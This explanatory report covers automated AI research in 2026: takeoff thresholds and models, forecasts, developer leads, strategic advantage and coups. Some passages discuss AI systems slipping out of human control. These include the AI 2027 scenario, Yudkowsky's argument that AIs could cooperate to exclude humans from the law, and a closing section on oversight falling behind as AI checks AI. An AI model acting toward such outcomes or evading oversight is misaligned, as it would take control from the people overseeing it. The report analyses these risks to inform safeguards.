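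But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Suppose Anthropic's uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The average gain would still be 9% a point, but over the last six points it would be about 18%, above the threshold.

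### How easily the verdict changes

The threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%, which would reverse the conclusion.

Faster growth in research effort has the opposite effect, because it means companies needed more effort to make the same progress. This growth may well be above threefold now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this kind of compute out because they thought inference was probably still a small part of research spending.

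The table shows the threshold for several combinations of growth rates. Only the 15% for threefold growth in both is from the paper. The rest come from applying its formula to other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold if research effort grows 3-fold a year | Threshold if research effort grows 5-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 27% |
| 3-fold | 15% | 23% |
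| 5-fold | 11% | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 11% |

The observed 9% is above the threshold in only one of the eight cases, and that case fits poorly with how fast the index has risen. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 127 in April 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or nearly 17 points a year. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) must have grown about 13-fold a year. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year over the long run. If efficiency grew threefold a year, training compute grew about 4.3-fold, which matches that rate, but tenfold efficiency growth would mean training compute grew only 1.3-fold.

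Training compute has been hard to estimate since 2024, so this doesn't rule out the tenfold figure. But if efficiency did grow tenfold while training compute kept growing at its usual rate, 6.5 must be too high. A value of about 4.4 would fit the index and would raise the threshold back to about 11%.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain per point from spending. Older research implies that one more point on the index is equivalent to 15% to 30% more compute for running AI (inference). Multiplying this percentage by the share of the research budget spent on inference gives the gain in research effort. A company would therefore reach the 15% threshold by spending about half of its research budget on inference if the true figure is 30%, or all of it if the figure is 15%. No leading company publishes this share, but if companies keep moving money from salaries to agents,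 the loop will get stronger even if the improvement from one model to the next doesn't grow.

The numbers therefore favour "not yet", by a margin that better data could erase.

### Evidence since September

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the main new measurement. It estimates how much faster the models are improving, not how much research effort each point adds, so it can't be compared directly with the 15%. A self-sustaining loop could double a company's pace, but so could a one-off gain or a rapid increase in inputs.

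AI progress nearly doubled in speed recently without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. At roughly the same time, reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering, and developers focused more on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, the new doubling has a different main cause from the earlier one.

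Informal polls from October 2026, in which Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about 12x, allow a rough update of the 9% gain per point. The March estimate was 4x, so the estimated speed-up tripled in seven months. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's index between early 2024 and late 2025. At twice that pace, they would have gained about 15 points in seven months, and tripling over 15 points is a gain of about 8% per point. This is weak evidence because the two surveys asked different questions in different ways, but it doesn't suggest that the gain per point has passed 15%.

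A point on one index may also represent something different from a point on the other. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, while high scores on Epoch AI's depend more on mathematics. He considers the coding and agent tasks more important for starting a feedback loop. If his guess is right, a threshold calculated on Epoch AI's index may not apply to progress measured on Anthropic's.

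METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such an extrapolation would look just as convincing if growth were about to slow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report on public models, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. This may make it harder to tell whether growth will continue or is about to slow.

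### Forethought's simulations

A company could also pass the threshold and still speed up only slowly. To estimate how fast things would go, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a model for Forethought in August 2025. It begins when a company has fully automated its research by replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much labour, while its stock of chips stays fixed. The outcome depends mainly on three numbers:

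- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. This draws partly on a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20.
- **The returns to research effort, *r*.** The median is 1.2, and the chance that *r* is above 1 is about 60%.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** Efficiency can still improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten, which is about 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden say that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

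The model lowers *r* a little with every doubling of software, so that it reaches zero at the limit. When the model is run many times with values drawn from these ranges, at least three years of ordinary AI progress fit into one year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten years do in about 20%. The same progress fits into four months in about 40% and 10% of runs, respectively. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

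The 60% chance of three years' progress depends less on *r* than it might seem. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently contributed half of all AI progress. If software then improves eight times as fast and compute contributes nothing, overall progress is four times as fast as before. A company that held this pace for a year would make four years of progress even without further acceleration.

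Making ten years of progress in one year would require much more. Returns to research would have to stay high for a long time, and software would need room to improve by more than ten orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. Davidson and Houlden think that making 30 years of progress in one year would take either a gain of 30 orders of magnitude or a completely new approach to AI.

The model leaves out anything humans might do to slow the process, such as pausing to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. It also leaves out new chips, which would speed up progress.

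### How the authors of AI 2027 revised their forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which automated research leads within a few years to superintelligence and possibly to loss of human control. Its forecasts centred on a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do the work of a company's programmers if each were as good as the company's best, worked 30 times as fast, and were copied 30 times. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave a median arrival date for this system of 2027 from one method and 2028 from another, using estimates by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. A month later, an updated version of the first method gave a median of 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052.

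In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced these methods in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Lifland's median settings put the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 under the old method with the closest matching settings. About two of the five years' difference come from expecting AI to speed up research less before then. The old method didn't account for ideas getting harder to find, so if AI doubled research productivity, progress stayed twice as fast forever. It also contained a bug that exaggerated how soon AI would speed up research. The other three years come in roughly equal parts from new estimates of how coding ability improves, slower growth in chips and staff, and including experimental compute for the first time.

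The new model has three stages. The first extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, to estimate when AI could replace all of a company's programmers. The second estimates how long AI would then take to match the research taste of the best human researcher. In the third, humans are no longer needed, and the model projects how AI systems improve themselves.

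Research taste is the main driver of that last stage. Once coding is automated, better coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. Progress therefore depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

With Lifland's median settings, if better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. Even if they don't, takeoff could take only a few years, because the number of chips keeps growing. The model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it takes less than three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out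 the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

The revised *AI 2027* model corrected real errors, but progress in 2026 has been faster than it would suggest. Mowshowitz points out that the doubling METR measured at Anthropic came several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* schedule. If AI caused most of that doubling, the revision may have lowered the estimate of AI's early contribution too much.

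### A simpler model from METR

The AI Futures model has 33 parameters. One of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can by itself move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa therefore built a version with eight parameters, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa's version assumes that AI takes over a growing share of research tasks without ever reaching 100%, and that the tasks left to humans limit the overall speed of research, as in Amdahl's law.

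Even with these cautious assumptions, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. In most simulations, a company produces 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. The date depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate the next set of tasks. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

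Kwa's model is about when automation happens, not how fast takeoff would go afterwards. It leaves out superhuman research taste, which could make takeoff much faster. It is also hard to check against the past, because AI did little research before 2025.

The reports from Anthropic suggest that the starting point of Kwa's model may already be out of date. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, for an uplift of 1.3 to 2. If the uplift at Anthropic was about 10 by October, as Cotra estimates, the same formula implies that AI could already do 90% of those tasks. On the model's other assumptions, AI would then reach 99% between about 2028 and 2030, though this projection is only as reliable as Cotra's estimate.

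### Predictions from people

In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Jack Clark estimated a chance of about 60% that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. His estimate for 2027 was 30%. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he based the forecast on public evidence, mostly many benchmarks on which AI had gone from poor to excellent within a year or two. For example, the best score on a test of reproducing published papers' results rose from about 22% to 96% in fifteen months.

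AI agents did not match human researchers at improving small language models through further training. Their best scores were 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions that humans had made. Clark doesn't expect full automation in 2027, mainly because he has not yet seen AI show the kind of creativity that produces major new ideas. But, like Anthropic, he thinks most progress doesn't depend on such ideas, so AI may be able to build its successors without them. If full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods have some fundamental flaw. In interviews that Field and colleagues published in March 2026, researchers at frontier companies tended to share his confidence, while academics were more doubtful.

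Forecasters outside the companies were more cautious a year earlier. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions, how likely AI progress was to triple in pace, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

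Both groups then forecast again, this time supposing that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' hardly moved, at 20.5%. The groups therefore largely agreed about how such an ability would affect the pace of research, but they disagreed far more about its effects on society. For each extreme event on METR's list, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the superforecasters put the chance below 0.5% and the specialists put it above 18%. METR warns that the panel was small and that some of the medians are fragile.

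The 8% now looks too low, because a tripling is much easier to imagine than it was in August 2025. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise 1.9 times as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast again since October 2025. Together, these make the recent pace about 3.6 times that of 2022 to 2024, or about 2.7 times using METR's lower figure for all developers. This doesn't settle the panel's question, which was about effective compute and requires the faster pace to last two years.

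Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts, and 2037 among the public.

Some prominent forecasters sharply shortened their timelines in 2026. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of mathematics, where AI went from failing at high-school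 competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

Patel argues that this kind of ability should be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a new theory more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, so an AI that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could be extremely valuable to them.

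This argument is good on motives but weaker on cost, because testing a training method at the largest scale costs much more than checking a proof. The comparison fits best for improvements that show up in small experiments.

Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they differed mainly over the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put this at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could match the best human researchers was 2031, but he now expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil argued on Patel's podcast in 2025 that human-level AI was three decades away, and his median for full automation is now 2040.

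### What the forecasters disagree about

Many of these forecasts can't be compared directly because they are about different things. Clark's 60% is about when full automation starts, while Forethought's 60% is about how fast progress would be afterwards. Forecasts also vary with how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI under one definition and 2116 under another.

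Forethought and the AI Futures Project disagree partly about *r*, the returns to research effort. Davidson and Houlden think progress would probably speed up after full automation even with a fixed stock of chips. Better research taste would not be enough to cause this speedup under Lifland's median settings. Both groups are very unsure, and each gives the other's answer a substantial probability.

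According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency, which is only about a year of ordinary progress. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several tenfold gains. The two pairs disagree about how soon *r* falls below 1, and past data can't settle this because nobody has yet pushed software that far on a fixed set of chips.

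Compute matters most for the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden give their company 900 times as much labour and the same number of chips. If labour and compute start out equally important, the formula in the previous section implies that research effort grows 30-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 1. At 0.8 it grows about 8-fold, the same as Davidson and Houlden's median for the initial speed-up, and at 0.5 it less than doubles. Someone who thinks labour and experiments are strong complements should therefore expect a modest takeoff even if *r* is high, at least until more chips arrive.

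Clark, Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about the starting date, and they can't settle it by comparing benchmark scores. Epoch AI looked at a survey in which people had forecast AI's benchmark results for 2025, and found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. It gives Lifland and Erdil as an example of two people who differ mainly over what follows from benchmark progress. If AI passes every coding test in 2027, one of them could see the last step before full automation and the other a very good coding tool.

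It is also unclear whether an early start would mean a fast takeoff. In the AI Futures model the two tend to go together, because settings that make AI more useful to research before full automation also make it more useful afterwards. In 17% of all simulations, and 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the feedback from research taste is at least as strong as the old *AI 2027* model assumed. Kokotajlo isn't sure that an early start makes a fast takeoff more likely, because if full automation arrives later, companies will have far more chips by then, and the first AI systems able to do all the research could then improve very quickly.

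## How a lead over rival developers could grow or shrink

Most takeoff forecasts model a single company, but several companies are trying to automate their research at about the same time. One of them will probably succeed a few months before the others. Whether that head start grows depends on *r* (the returns to research effort), on who has more chips, and on how quickly rivals can copy the leader. So far, no company has a large lead among publicly available models. In early December 2026, the best AI model available to download was about three months behind the best one on sale, although the leading companies may have stronger unreleased models.

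### Two developers, three months apart

Suppose two companies have the same number of chips, and each has equally good software on the day it fully automates its research. The follower does this three months after the leader, and neither learns anything from the other. Once a company has automated its research, its software improves according to the growth equation that Chan and colleagues use, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's.

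| Months since the leader automated | Progress slows (*λ* − *β* = −0.39) | Progress is steady (*λ* = *β*) | Progress accelerates (*λ* − *β* = 0.39) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| 12 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.30 | 1.59 | 5.9 |

With steady progress, three months is always two-thirds of a doubling, so the leader's software stays 2^(2/3), or 1.59, times better. If progress slows, each three months brings a smaller gain than the last, and the ratio drifts back towards 1. If it accelerates, solving the equation gives

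*A* = (1 − *t*/19)^(−2.56)

where *t* is the number of months since a company automated and its software quality *A* starts at 1. After 16 months, the leader is three months from the point where the equation gives infinity and the follower is six months from it. The follower is twice as far away, so the leader's software is 2^2.56, or about 5.9, times better.

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, because the inputs are uncertain and real growth would depart from the equation well before month 19. But the example shows why a lag measured in months can be misleading. The follower stays exactly three months behind while the difference in software quality nearly quadruples. To be as close to the leader in month 16 as it was in month 3, it would have to be only about 17 days behind.

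There is also a limit to how much software can improve on a fixed set of chips. When the leader gets close to that limit, the follower is only three months from the same point, and the ratio falls back towards 1. A lead in software alone is therefore temporary, and its lasting effects depend on what the leader does while it is ahead.

### Chips, revenue and secrecy

Extra chips can outweigh a three-month head start. In the growth equation, a developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With the *λ* of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, this makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so a follower with twice the leader's chips would overtake it less than two months after automating its own research. If *λ* were half as large, the follower would overtake in about five months.

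The developers with the best models now also tend to have the most chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, and *λ* is 0.7. It then moves along the same curve at a fifth of the leader's speed. Six months after the leader automates, the follower's software is as good as the leader's was 5.4 months earlier, but the follower needs another 27 months to reach the leader's current level. In the terms used in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the 5.4 months is the backward-looking gap and the 27 months is the forward-looking gap. Published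 comparisons usually give the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking gap requires a forecast. In this example, the backward-looking gap would make the follower look far closer than it is.

A lead in software can also become a lead in chips, because better models bring in more revenue to spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that this revenue can pay for data collection. A lead in chips lasts longer than a lead in software, since a rival that catches up on software three months later still has fewer chips.

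A leader could also extend its lead by keeping its best model for internal use. Rivals then couldn't train on the model's outputs or use it in their own research. Around the launch of GPT-5, most of the researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of what the public could use. Secrecy can lower a company's valuation, which depends on investors believing that it has a technical edge. Tom Davidson of Forethought suggested that companies might become more secretive once internal AI systems drove most of their research progress.

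A leader that kept its best models secret would also lose revenue it could have spent on chips. This loss matters less the faster its software improves. A company whose software doubles every month might gain more by using all its chips for research than by using some to serve customers and earn money for new ones. If doubling takes a year, it probably needs the customers. The early part of a takeoff could therefore look competitive from outside, with companies releasing their best models until the leader decided it would gain more by withholding its own.

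### How rivals keep up

Unlike the two companies in the example, real developers constantly learn from and copy each other. Researchers change jobs, gossip, publish papers, and work out what a rival must have done from the little it has made public. Just knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

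However, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models. Staff move in both directions, and the richest companies can pay the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day it came out might still need a three-month training run to produce its own version, while the leader continued to improve.

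This delay matters much more when progress accelerates. Followers that copy at a fixed delay stay the same number of months behind, but each month contains more progress, so the difference in software grows unless they copy faster and faster. Their own AI researchers might help, since reproducing a known result is easier than finding a new one, but long training runs would still limit how fast followers could copy.

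Distillation lets a follower benefit more directly from the leader's work, by collecting many outputs from a stronger model and training its own model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

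Distillation becomes less effective as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a test of competition mathematics, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do worse outside the benchmarks that their developers care about, and a developer still needs its own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also mainly helps a developer catch up, because overtaking the leader requires something the leader doesn't have.

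Theft could close the gap much faster. A rival that stole the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, could immediately use the leader's model for research, without waiting for a new training run. But it would still need enough chips to run millions of copies, and a leader with more chips could start to pull ahead again from the day of the theft. If it stole only the weights, the rival would also lack the leader's training methods, though the stolen model might help to reconstruct them.

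Epoch AI treats the effect of automated research on developers' leads as uncertain. Companies with more compute can run more of the best AI systems on their own research, so the gap in capabilities could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the effect as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

### The gap in 2026

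The leading developers are close together on public tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the Chinese developer Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first model due for open-weight release to score so well against the frontier, a sign of how far frontier abilities have spread.

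*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the model matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The extra 29 days are the time since its release, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

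The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. One likely reason is that followers tune their models to the public tests, in which case the public scores understate the lag.

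Comparisons between countries are similarly easy to misread. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks didn't measure the capabilities Amodei was describing. Epoch AI later put a Chinese open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber, which is at the low end of his range.

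There is no clear sign that the overall lag grew in 2026. Epoch AI put it at around three months in October 2025 and later found an average of four months since January 2026. According to METR, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before over much of that period. Followers can't stay the same number of months behind a leader that doubles its pace unless they speed up too. They may have done so by copying, adding chips or using AI in their own research, but the lag alone isn't enough to tell which mattered most.

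The difference in ability may still have grown. The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Up to late 2025, the best score rose by nearly 17 points a year, a pace at which four months would correspond to fewer than 6 points. The gap would widen in this way if progress sped up while the lag stayed roughly the same length.

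All these comparisons use public models, as Raschka notes. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, while a follower releases its own at once, a measured lag of three months means an actual lag of six. So the 2026 figures are good evidence that frontier abilities spread within months of becoming public, but they provide little evidence about whether a company's internal lead, which matters most for automated research, is growing.

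### One project or many

In late 2008, long before these measurements, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one developer would pull away. Their exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias* is recorded in LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", a phrase quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and by "local" he meant within one AI. That AI would become far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

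Hanson expected many organisations to share ideas and grow together. He also expected growth to be very fast by historical standards, guessing that the economy might double in a week to a month. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was largely about who would share in that growth. Hanson thought that AIs could buy and sell parts of minds, including better hardware and redesigned software. If so, a developer with a better part could profit by selling it, and the buyers would improve too. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was overlooking how much an AI could gain by expanding and redesigning itself. He expected this to matter far more than having more or faster workers.

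Part of this dispute comes down to how a leader's head start compares with the time software takes to double. With steady growth, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(head start / doubling time)

A three-month head start gives a developer a 1.6-fold lead if software doubles every 4.5 months, but about an 8,000-fold lead if it doubles every week. Competitors that seem evenly matched today could therefore end up far apart if progress became fast enough, unless they also copied each other much faster.

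Developments up to 2026 fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. Companies sell access to their best models, ideas spread within months, and several developers are near the frontier. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about an AI that improves itself within weeks or hours, and none has done so yet. The close competition of 2026 is therefore much weaker evidence about what happens after full automation than about the period before it.

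Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether spreading the gains widely would protect humans. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky describes Hanson as approving of an economy run mostly by AIs with all sorts of motives. On this view, existing law would protect humans because AIs that broke it would risk losing their own legal protections. Hanson also argued that economists already understand how selfish creatures cooperate, and that a global economy of such creatures could survive with somewhat more policing. Yudkowsky replied that AIs would have no trouble cooperating and would use this to cut humans out of their legal system. He argued that they could, for example, inspect their advisers' source code, which would remove many of the problems selfish humans have in trusting one another.

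*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* objects that property rights have often failed when someone else could use the property much more productively. Farmers used force to take land from nomads, and English landowners used it to enclose common land. Competition among AI developers therefore prevents a single project from dominating the rest, but it doesn't guarantee that people keep their position.

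### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom calls the extreme version of a lead a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence*, he defined it as technological and other advantages sufficient for a project or state to "achieve complete world domination". A company with much better software than anyone else could still fall short of this if it depended on a power grid, foreign chip factories and a government able to shut it down.

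Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, offers a way to test how far better technology translates into economic power. The report models competition between a leading and a following economic bloc. Its formula for relative income is equivalent to

income ratio = (capital ratio)^*α* × (technology ratio × deployment ratio)^(1 − *α*)

Here income means output per person, and *α* is capital's share of output, for which a third is a common textbook value. Deployment is how widely a bloc uses AI across its economy. If the sixfold software lead from month 16 of the earlier example became a sixfold lead in technology, with everything else equal, the leader's income would be 6^(2/3), or about 3.3, times the follower's. If the follower had deployed AI more widely and so had twice as much labour per person as the leader, the ratio would fall to about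 2.1.

A ratio of 3.3 would be a large economic advantage, but far from world domination. Sytsma uses a hundredfold income gap as a threshold for the most severe cases. With equal capital and deployment, a gap that large would require technology 1,000 times better. In the two-developer example, the leader's software doesn't become 1,000 times better than the follower's until the last week before the equation gives infinity, when the equation no longer describes anything real. A three-month software lead would therefore not produce a hundredfold income gap on its own.

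Sytsma finds that ordinary economic feedback could widen a bloc's lead. Better technology encourages wider deployment, experience from deployment improves the technology, and the income pays for hardware that allows still more deployment. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when these feedbacks keep widening its lead, so that the follower can't catch up soon enough to matter. This can happen even if each gap would shrink on its own.

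For example, suppose the technology gap and the deployment gap are equally large, and each would shrink by 20% a year on its own. If each also adds 30% of its size to the other every year, both grow by 10% a year. If each adds only 10%, both shrink by 10% a year. Whether the lead lasts in this example depends only on how much each gap adds to the other, since the 20% rate is the same in both cases.

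An intelligence explosion is thus only one route to lasting dominance. In Sytsma's simulations, some leads fade as technology spreads and others grow into extreme dominance. The results depend on strong assumptions, including that AI can replace human workers completely, works reliably and stays under human control. The simulations also use very wide ranges of inputs because nobody knows the real values. The results are a reason to take lasting dominance seriously, but they don't show how likely it is.

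Military power might depend less on the size of the economy. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A cyberattack requires no new factories. In some fields, defenders also have to do far more physical work than attackers. For example, a biological virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine.

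Even superhuman AI might not quickly produce better weapons other than cyberweapons, because these still require experiments, specialised materials and supply chains, all of which take time. In cyber conflict, defenders can use AI too, so attack and defence might keep pace with each other. Better AI software seems most likely to give the leading developer power over others if it can attack through computers, its rivals' defences depend on much older AI, and it acts before they catch up.

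### Rivals that act first

A state can fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage without being certain of it. Chan and colleagues, citing *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warn that this prospect could tempt rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. The two-developer example helps explain why. If progress is accelerating and the follower waits from month 3 to month 16, the leader's advantage grows from about 1.6 to 6.

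Sytsma's simulations suggest that waiting would also make a response much less effective, even if the later response were more intense. In them, followers can delay or avoid a lead that grows through deployment and investment, but their efforts generally have little effect once an intelligence explosion is driving the lead. A government that believed this would want to act before it had proof.

Early proof would be hard to get. A three-month lead looks almost the same in month 3 whether progress is about to slow down or speed up. If *r* is below 1, the follower can safely wait because the gap shrinks by itself. But the gap grows if *r* is above 1, and waiting could then do the follower serious harm. Nobody has measured *r* under full automation, and a software takeoff requires no new buildings that a satellite could see. A state could therefore attack a rival whose progress would soon have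 faded, or do nothing while a real takeoff happened in secret.

Better information would reduce both risks. Chan and colleagues recommend that states share information about incidents, agree on which early warning signs to report, and run war games of an intelligence explosion. They also want states to clarify whether and how they would deter each other from scaling up automated research. A clear threat might discourage a dangerous scale-up, but it could also increase the pressure to scale up in secret. Fear of falling behind also makes it harder for any country or company to slow down alone.

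### Power within a country

A small group could also use advanced AI against its own society. It would need a large enough advantage over the courts, officials, police and citizens who could otherwise stop it, but not necessarily a lead over every other developer. A company three months ahead of its closest competitor might be years ahead of a government department that is slow to adopt new software.

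People who seize power normally need many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse illegal orders. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. Chan and colleagues raise this possibility, citing *AI-enabled coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, among other work. They expect it to become a danger in the longer run, as states automate key functions. Before then, people with secret or privileged access to the best models could use them to persuade important decision-makers.

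Chan and colleagues argue that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so governments need to begin before the capabilities exist. They suggest requiring government AI systems to obey the law, and publishing information about how those systems should behave. They also suggest using AI to strengthen the checks between branches of government. Some safeguards against a takeoff could be abused. For example, a government with the power to slow AI research could slow every company except one it favoured.

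Giving more people access to capable AI is another safeguard. Citizens and civil society groups could use it to detect and challenge unlawful conduct, and the group in power would have less of an advantage. Open-weight models help because no company or government can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But the same access helps attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

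## How human oversight could fall behind

The feedback loop that could put a company ahead of its rivals could also make its AI research harder for its own staff to follow. People at the leading companies still set research priorities and decide whether to train or release a system, but they can do this well only if they understand what their AI systems are doing. AI systems can produce work faster than people can check it, and people who stop doing the work may lose the skill to judge it. Companies then use AI systems to check other AI systems, and a flawed system that helps train its successor could pass on its flaws.

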